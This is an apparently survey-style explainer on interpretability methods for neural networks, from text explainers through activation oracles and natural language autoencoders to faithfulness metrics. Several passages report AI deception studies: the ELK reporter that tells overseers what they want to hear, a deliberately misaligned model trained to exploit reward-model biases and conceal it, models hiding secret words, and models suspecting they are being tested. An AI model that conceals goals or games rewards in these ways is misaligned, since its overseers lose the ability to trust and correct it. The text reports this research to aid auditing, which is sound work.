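An explainer trained on bird watchers' sentences receives the first photograph and the answer "grebe", and writes "because it has a red eye". This explains A's decision well, since A would have answered "albatross" if the eye had been dark. It is wrong for B, which would still have answered "grebe" with a dark eye, but not if the bird had been on land.

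The explainer can't give each classifier its own explanation, because it receives the same photograph and the same answer for both. Adding the classifier's confidence score to the input would not help in this case, because the scores are also equal. A larger explainer or better reference explanations would not help either.

If the bank trained a separate explainer for each classifier, the training examples would differ in the two middle rows, where the classifiers disagree. But if most photographs show grebes on water and albatrosses on land, the classifiers will rarely disagree. The people who write the reference explanations also see only a photograph and a label. Asked to justify "grebe" for a dark-eyed bird on water, they might well mention its long neck, which neither classifier uses. To find out that B relies on water, someone has to alter the photographs and record how B's labels change.

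Ambsdorf found a similar problem in a larger system that answers questions about images. One network predicts the answer, and a language model explains it using the question, the answer and the first network's internal features. Ambsdorf trained a version of the explainer without those features, so that it had only the text of the question and the answer, and no access to the image. He scored both versions by METEOR, which measures word overlap with reference explanations and counts synonyms as matches:

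| What the explainer received | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and features | 20.56 | 19.24 |
| Question and answer | 21.63 | 19.15 |
| Answer only | 17.97 | 8.75 |

VQA-X contains questions about images, and e-SNLI-VE replaces the premise in e-SNLI with an image. Removing every trace of the image and of the first network's computation barely changed the scores. On VQA-X, even the answer alone was enough to get most of the score, because an answer such as "snowboarding" suggests what a person would write.

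The explanations did get worse. One image showed a person riding a horse, and the text to be checked against it described a person ordering an omelette at a diner. The explainer without features wrote that a person can't be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time. Ambsdorf noticed such errors by reading examples, not through a formal study with raters. Still, the result shows that an explainer can match reference explanations well without any information about the decision process.

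### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a more general case against explaining one model with another. A black box is a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow, and Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of its behaviour. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong", because if the second model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box.

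Rudin then considers a second model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which ones. She concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

Rudin also argues that agreement between two models doesn't show that they use the same information. COMPAS is a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A model whose explanation is "this person will be arrested because they are black" could predict COMPAS's output well and still misdescribe how COMPAS works.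 She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions".

The first argument is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to a second model that has to replace the whole black box. An explanation of one decision can be true without doing that. For example, "Classifier A would have answered 'albatross' if the eye had been dark" is correct but incomplete, since nobody could rebuild A from it.

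Another reply, from Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024), is that science has never insisted on strict truth. Scientists deliberately distort things in their models, and Sullivan wants to separate such useful idealisations from deceptive explanations. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats gas molecules as if they never attracted each other, but it predicts pressure well under known conditions. Physicists have compared the law with real gases and know where it fails. Hendricks and Ehsan, by contrast, never fitted their explainers to the target's inner workings or tested them against those workings, so there is little reason to regard the explainers' sentences as simplified accounts of them.

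Rudin's point about COMPAS is therefore a stronger objection to these explainers than her claim that every explanation must be wrong. It also means the 90% figure may overstate how many explanations are correct, since some that agree with the black box could be wrong about its reasons.

She recommends avoiding the black box. She reports that a model with three short rules about age and past crimes, which anyone can read, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. She limits her argument to high-stakes decisions and to finding faults in models. Her argument is most persuasive for tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal records, where simple models often do as well as complex ones. She thinks that image classifiers can also become more interpretable without losing accuracy, but concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for them.

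### A reporter that predicts its human judge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), that giving the explainer access to the target's activations doesn't solve the problem if the explainer is still trained to match people's judgments.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The owner chooses actions that lead to a picture of a safe diamond. But a thief, or the system's own actions, could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would look the same. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. The owner therefore trains a second part, the reporter, to read those activations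 and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter learns from those. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor has represented about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what a person who watched it would believe, and gives that as the answer.

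As long as people judge every training example correctly, the translator and the simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. But when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse, because training would then favour the simulator. If people answer 1,000 questions and get 10 wrong, the simulator reproduces all 1,000 answers, including the mistakes, whereas the translator matches only 990.

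Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and look for a way each could fail. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the examples with what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would fail on these examples, but one that simulates an exceptionally thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, might pass. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. In another remedy, AI assistants teach people more physics, but the predictor may learn some things from data far more easily than anyone could discover and explain them.

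Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state, since a simulator needs only the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, describe how a simulator could still earn this reward. It could use the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the stories a human observer would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting what the state represents.

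These are constructed cases, so they show that training could produce a simulator, not that it would. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and that direct translation seems plausible at first sight because the predictor already models the situation. They want a method that still works when AI systems far exceed human understanding, so they reject any method with even one conceivable failure, which is a stricter standard than a bird classifier needs.

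For an explainer that receives only inputs and decisions, the argument holds even without a clever thief. Direct translation is impossible because the explainer has no access to the deciding network's internal state. Ehsan and colleagues even aimed for human simulation, training their network to output what a person would have said about the same move.

### When a good justification is enough

Like the trainee loan officer, someone learning to recognise birds has no particular interest in how a network decides. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) taught people to tell similar species apart. Their method takes photographs of two species and finds a region in one that, when copied into the other, pushes the classifier towards the species the region came from. People who saw these regions as well as ordinary examples learned better than people who saw only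 the examples.

These regions depend on how the classifier responds, so they help students only if the classifier relies on the right features. For classifier B, the method could highlight the water, and students could learn to identify grebes by their surroundings. A sentence about the red eye would teach them much better, even though it would be unfaithful to B.

Justifications also help people check answers, just as the bank's clerk could check "too much existing debt" against the applicant's file. If the explainer justifies a wrong label by citing a red belly that isn't there, a bird watcher has good reason to reject the label, but only if they can see the photograph. The phrase critic could weaken this check, because it would search for a sentence that supports the wrong label and also fits the picture.

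Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, make a similar case for medicine. They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match the process that produced their judgments, and that we rely on those explanations anyway. They cite an experiment in which teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted regions of the X-ray. The radiologists became better at telling when to follow or overrule the system. This supports explanations that experts can check against the evidence, but it is weaker support for sentences from a trained explainer, which can mention things that aren't in the image.

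A justification is least useful when something goes wrong inside the target. Ehsan and colleagues motivate their work partly with such cases, in which a robot fails and its operator must decide whether to try again, train it more or report a fault to the manufacturer. An explainer trained on players' remarks would produce the kind of explanation a human player might give, perhaps that a log arrived too late. If the real cause was an error in the robot's estimate of how good each move was, the operator would look for the fault in the wrong place.

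## Training a second network on internal activations

An explainer that receives only inputs and decisions can't tell apart two networks that make the same decision for different reasons. But such networks generally compute different activations, so an explainer that reads activations may be able to give each network its own explanation. Since 2024, researchers have built such explainers by training one language model to describe the activations of another.

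Researchers have used two main signals to train the second network. Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders learn to describe an activation well enough for another network to rebuild it from the description.

### Putting an activation in place of a word

A language model converts each token of its input into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which replaces the list at every position with a new list of the same length. These new lists are the activations. The embedding for "bank" is the same in every text, but its activation halfway up the stack also depends on the preceding words, so it can differ between a text about rivers and one about loans.

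Activations and embeddings have the same length, so a researcher can copy an activation out of the target model and insert it into a second copy of the model, the explainer, in place of a word's embedding. The explainer's prompt might be "Layer 18: ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with the activation replacing the embedding of the first question mark. The explainer then answers as it would any other prompt.

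Activations from different layers can differ greatly in size. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, therefore rescale the target's activation v before adding it to the explainer's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. h′ depends on the direction of v but not on its length. For example, if each list had only two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), then ‖h‖ would be 5, v/‖v‖ would be (0, 1), and h′ would be (3, 9).

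An ordinary language model can sometimes describe an inserted activation without being trained to, but training helps a lot. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 as both target and explainer, a trained explainer got 64% right and an untrained one got 38%.

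### Questions with known answers

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024. Each of its training examples consists of an activation, a question about it and the answer. Nobody can read the answer off the activation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, the researchers therefore first give the target model a prompt designed to put a chosen attribute into its activations. For example, the prompt might tell the model to talk like a pirate. Another language model writes both the prompt and a matching question and answer, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and "Like a pirate's".

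Training then lowers −log p(answer | activation, question), the same kind of loss used for the written explanations in earlier sections. The explainer doesn't see the instruction about pirates, so it has to get the answer from the activation or guess.

Karvonen and colleagues trained on a wider mix of tasks and called the resulting explainers activation oracles. They kept the LatentQA questions and added seven sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They also added a third task, predicting up to 20 tokens just before or after the place the activation came from. Examples for this task can be made from any text, and they made up roughly 600,000 of the million training examples.

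The oracles could then answer questions very different from those in training. In one test, the researchers used 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The oracle had learned only from activations of the original Gemma 2. When asked for the secret word, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, models had secret instructions in code, and the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. But having the model continue a message that begins "The secret is", which requires no activations, worked even better in this second test.

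An oracle that finds a secret word 21% of the time is usually wrong, so it helps to know which of its answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) measured accuracies between 17% and 65% across four oracles and tested ways to tell right answers from wrong ones. For free-text answers, the best indicator was how often twenty sampled answers agreed.

The objection that Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised about their reporter also applies to an oracle. The oracle learns from questions that someone can answer, but auditors want to use it on questions that nobody can answer. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the oracle research, a target model may have represented several facts about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality could draw that conclusion itself and report it as something the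 target had represented.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained further on models with secret words can develop blind spots for the very concepts covered in that training.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic. A training step goes as follows:

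1. The target model, which stays unchanged throughout, processes a text. The researchers copy one activation h, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way up the stack, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the target, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that ends at the layer h came from, reads only z and outputs a list of numbers ĥ as its estimate of h.
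4. The loss is the squared distance between the two lists, ‖h − ĥ‖².

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor turns the description "a rhyme about a rabbit" into (0.8, 0.6), so the loss is (−0.2)² + 0.2² = 0.08. It turns "a recipe for soup" into (1, 0), so the loss is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8.

The reconstructor learns in the usual way, through small changes to its parameters that bring ĥ closer to h. This doesn't work for the verbalizer because choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, as it was for the networks that classify a document from an extract, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖². Training then makes the descriptions with above-average rewards more probable. Here the rewards are −0.08 and −0.8, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to mention the rabbit.

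This loss does not require the descriptions to be readable English, and in some early runs they became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways.

The first is a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and, for each, lists the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to estimate the activation from the list. As a result, the verbalizer already writes English when reinforcement learning begins.

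The second is a penalty on drifting away from that style. The verbalizer's full objective is roughly

−‖h − ĥ‖² − β · D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its probabilities for the next word have moved from those it had after the warm start, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The lists used for the warm start are guesses about what a model might be representing, because Opus 4.5 writes them from the text without access to the activation. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

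### How much survives the round trip

The size of the loss means little alone, because some sets of activations vary more than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The denominator is the error of a system that ignores the description and always outputs h̄. A system with that same error scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

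Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor outputs (0.7, 0.1) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, which average 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE formula only compares lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true.

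The researchers tested separately whether the descriptions became more informative, for example by having another model classify the original text from the description alone. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, classification accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

### Edits, bad data and a deliberately misaligned model

If a description captures something the target model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break, before the second line began, mentioned a rabbit.

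The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the target's activation at the line break. The edit worked about half the time, producing endings such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

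This suggests that the activation contained a plan for the rhyme. But adding a direction that stands for "mouse" might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not there was a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but a formula elsewhere in the prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 mostly gave even numbers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, odd numbers became much more common, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's choices, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour with the publicly available version of Opus 4.6.

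NLAs have also helped researchers find a fault in a model's training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the only apparent cue in the message, the word "vodka". This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. This finding doesn't depend on whether each description was faithful, because anyone with access to the data can check it.

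In the most demanding test, an AI agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned, and had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits. The model's training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

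In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for looking inside the model. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its parameters also held what that model had learned from the invented study. An activation about chocolate might have made the verbalizer recall the study even if the target wasn't using that knowledge at the time. This may not matter to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the target model either way, but it makes the audit weaker evidence that the description reflected what the activation contained.

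The researchers also checked whether the verbalizer and reconstructor were using a private code. They tested the reconstructor on descriptions that they had paraphrased, shuffled by passage, or translated into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. A code that relied on particular words or their order would probably not have survived translation. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but this isn't evidence of a code, because shortening a description also removes information.

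### Right themes, wrong details

Descriptions often contain confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 wrongly described the text as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real collection of such records. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text's subject.

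The rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat throughout training. One might have expected it to fall, because when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three other models, all open-weight, and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it.

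One source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name but gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". A wrong name can still earn a reward if it helps the reconstructor detect that the activation concerns a person's name.

These percentages may overstate the problem, because Lek and colleagues checked claims only against the source text. A correct statement about what the model was about to write could count as unsupported. But nobody has a comparable way to check statements about the model's internal processing, and there is no reason to assume the verbalizer makes fewer mistakes in those statements.

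Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. Claims that recur at several positions in a text are also more likely to be true. Looking for repetition takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer writes a paragraph for every activation. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a way to search for specific threats, such as an attacker's instructions hidden in a document, with less compute. On three of four datasets, describing just 5% of the positions, chosen by their place in the conversation, achieved about 96% of the success rate of describing all of them.

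### Does the answer come from the activation?

An explainer may answer a question about an activation correctly without using the activation. Li and colleagues tested this by giving a language model the original text and the question but no activation. On factual questions about currencies and similar matters, Llama 3.1 got 64% right, the same as the LatentQA-trained explainer that read activations. Another model, Ministral, got 68% right from the text and 61% from activations. Reaching this accuracy therefore did not require information from inside the target model.

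Li and colleagues then trained target models on facts about invented people, which the explainer had never seen. In one set, the facts fitted the stereotypes that go with each name, so an explainer could guess them. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third, both the people and the facts were pure fantasy. For country of origin, the scores were:

| Facts about the invented people | Explainer reads activations | Same base model, question in plain text |
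|---|---|---|
| Fit the stereotype of the name | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% |

The explainer did well only when it could guess the answer from its own general knowledge. In a reversed test, the fantasy facts were stored in the explainer but not in the target. The explainer still gave those facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the type of fact, although they couldn't have come from the target.

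Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, raise a related problem they call text inversion. An oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby words, so it may recover those words from an activation and answer from them, as someone who read the text could. Their longer account of the experiments describes a test in which recovering the words would not help. They took identical neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that a model had written both while solving complete problems and while solving problems with a missing number. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

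In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It kept replying "10" or "12", whether the answer was 138 or −8,369. The same researchers also found some successes. When they slightly altered a model's activations to make it talk like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

Later evidence that explainers read activations is stronger. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles recovered biographical facts that only the target network had been trained on. The explainers in Li and colleagues' experiments failed to do this. The oracles' broader training may explain the difference.

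Torrielli and colleagues answer the objection about text inversion more directly. They gave the same prompts to models that were each concealing the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and described the models' activations using released NLAs trained only on the original models. None of the prompts contained any of the three words. The descriptions included the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions in the shared text, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this, because both were the same for all three words. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, similarly recovered the secret word for most such models by describing the difference between a model's activations and those of its original.

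Explainers can read information that exists only inside the target, but not reliably. Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include a version without activations, to show how much of a score comes from sources other than the activations.

### Identifying a state without describing what it does

A description can draw on the activation and still misdescribe its role. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that reconstruction can't detect this, because it only tests whether the description picks out the right activation. In their example of the model that softens bad news, the description also mentions the words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry". Those words may be enough to reconstruct it. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social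 class would hardly change the score.

The edit from "reward" to "penalty" seems to contradict this, because changing a word about the activation's role changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows the activation affects the choice, but not whether it is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. They add that the evidence came from intervening in the model, not from the reconstruction score.

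They make a similar point about one of Anthropic's main uses for NLAs, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The NLAs' descriptions indicated such a suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. This is good evidence that some activations differ between tests and real use, but activations that only responded to an artificial prompt format would produce the same pattern.

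This argument is about what the score can establish, and it doesn't show that the descriptions are usually wrong. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) shows that an NLA can score well even when its text is implausible. Zhang and Turner gave an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B a warm start on entirely implausible statements about what the model might be thinking. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Much of the plausibility of an ordinary NLA's descriptions therefore comes from Claude's guesses in the warm start.

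Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee what a reader will learn from the descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would mistake rewards for penalties and penalties for rewards.

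He also tested what readers learn from the descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true summary and several fluent alternatives with one or two false details. Automated judges could usually tell from an NLA description which conversation it came from, but they had trouble picking the true summary over the false ones. A language model judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, where 0% means no better than with shuffled descriptions and 100% means perfect. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%.

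Another test examined whether the NLA descriptions covered the target's own processing, specifically whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, although a simple classifier could find this information in the activations. The NLA therefore failed to put into words information that the activations contained.

Šekrst and Geld suggest separating the parts of a description that identify an activation from those that describe its effects, and marking the latter as hypotheses until someone tests them. To test one, a researcher can follow the rabbit experiment by editing the claim and checking whether the reconstructed activation changes. If it does, the researcher applies the difference to the target and checks whether its behaviour changes as predicted. This takes more work than reading a description, but less than tracing the model's computation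 from scratch.

### Rewarding more than a single best guess

Lek and colleagues try to reduce confabulation by changing the reward. In the original method, the reconstructor must output a single estimate, so the verbalizer is not rewarded for some kinds of useful information.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). If the reconstructor has no description and guesses "right", the squared error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, depending on the true direction, and averages 2. If the verbalizer writes "horizontal", which is true and rules out half the possibilities, and the reconstructor guesses "right" again, the error is 0 or 4, which still averages 2. No other guess of length 1 does better in either case, so the verbalizer gains no reward by writing the description.

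An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" indicates that the original was "right". The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise at many levels, from almost no noise to almost pure noise. The verbalizer can therefore earn a reward for a description that narrows down the possibilities, even when it doesn't change the best single guess.

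The table gives the share of claims that contradicted the source text or had no support in it:

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained by the original method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions were about as useful as the original method's for classifying the source text, with accuracies within one percentage point. Flow-NLA scored slightly higher than the original method for Gemma, and lower for the other two models, at predicting whether the target would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

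Flow-NLA makes confabulation less common, but well over half of its claims still lack support. Lek and colleagues relied on an automated judge and caution that other differences between the training runs may explain part of the improvement. The new reward still depends only on recovering the activation, so a wrong name can increase the reward if it helps remove the noise.

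## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Many of the explainers described so far were scored on how closely their explanations resembled reference explanations. BLEU, the most common of these scores, is a poor measure of plausibility because it only counts shared words and phrases, and a small change in wording can reverse the meaning. Deleting "not" from "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" keeps nearly every phrase but makes the argument absurd.

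BLEU doesn't measure faithfulness either. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that predicts B when the correct label is A. The reference explanation supports A, so the network gets a higher BLEU score if its own explanation also supports A, even though it answered B. In the paper's experiments with sentence pairs from SNLI, four systems had BLEU scores within two points of each other, but differed widely in how much their explanations helped an observer predict their answers.

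### Predicting the decision

Someone who understands how a network decides should be able to predict its decisions. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer, called the simulator, do this. The simulator can be a person or another network. The basic measurement compares how well it predicts the original network's decisions with and without the explanation.

An explanation can help too easily. If a loan network writes "this application deserves rejection", the observer can predict the decision perfectly without learning any reason for it. Hase and colleagues call this leakage. They don't treat it as a fault in itself, because a good reason often points clearly to one answer. By their estimate, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI give away the label. They therefore score leaking and non-leaking explanations separately:

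1. Train a simulator to predict the target network's decisions from the input and the explanation. Sometimes hide one of the two, so that it learns to use both.
2. For each case, check whether the simulator can predict the decision from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation leaks.
3. Have the simulator predict the decision from the input alone, then from the input and the explanation together. The case scores 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
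4. Average the scores within each group, then take the mean of the two averages.

In symbols, the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is

LAS = ½ (G₀ + G₁), where Gₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ [c(x, e) − c(x)]

The group G₀ contains the n₀ non-leaking cases and G₁ the n₁ leaking ones. The term c(x, e) is 1 if the simulator predicts correctly from the input x and explanation e, and 0 if it doesn't. The term c(x) is defined the same way for predictions from the input alone.

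Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the simulator predicts 60 decisions correctly from the input alone and all 80 with the explanation, so G₁ = 20/80 = 0.25. For the other 20, it predicts 12 correctly from the input alone and 10 with the explanation, so G₀ = −2/20 = −0.10. The LAS is (0.25 − 0.10)/2 = 0.075, or 7.5 points. The unadjusted gain is 18 points, from 72 correct predictions to 90, even though the explanations that didn't leak lowered the simulator's accuracy.

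Hase and colleagues compared four ways of arranging T5 models, using T5 as the simulator too. The table gives LAS in points and, for SNLI, how often the simulator was right when it had the explanation:

| Source of the explanations | Simulator accuracy, SNLI | LAS, SNLI | LAS, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Explains every possible answer, then chooses one | 99.8% | 6.7 | 10.3 |
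| Answers, then explains that answer | 100.0% | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Explains, then answers from input and explanation | 93.9% | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Learns both tasks, but explains without using its answer | 93.7% | −15.8 | −7.1 |

The system in the second row resembles NILE. Its explanations scored close to human ones, and the margins of error are too wide to say which were better. The answer-first system shows why the adjustment matters. The simulator could predict its SNLI answers almost perfectly, but much of that success came from leakage or from sentence pairs that were easy anyway.

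The researchers also asked online workers to rate explanations on a five-point scale. The ratings hardly correlated with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer, so people's approval partly reflects how clearly an explanation states its conclusion.

A T5 simulator is an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 cases, their judgments of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but their scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately (0.29).

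### Predicting decisions on new inputs

Leakage is a problem because LAS has the simulator predict the same decision that the explanation is about. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by having an observer predict the model's answer for a different input. The observer sees a patient's details and the model's answer that the patient has heart disease. It then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The observer knows the first answer either way, so an explanation that only repeats that answer gives it no new information.

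Their score, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, and the NSG is 0.3. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The second input came from real records and differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They tested 18 models, from the very small Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five language models acted as observers, some of them among the 18, and the researchers averaged the results over all five.

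Explanations from each of the 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which gives NSGs of 11% to 37%. Averaged over the models, the NSG ranged from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But even for Qwen3-32B, whose NSG was 36%, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 78%.

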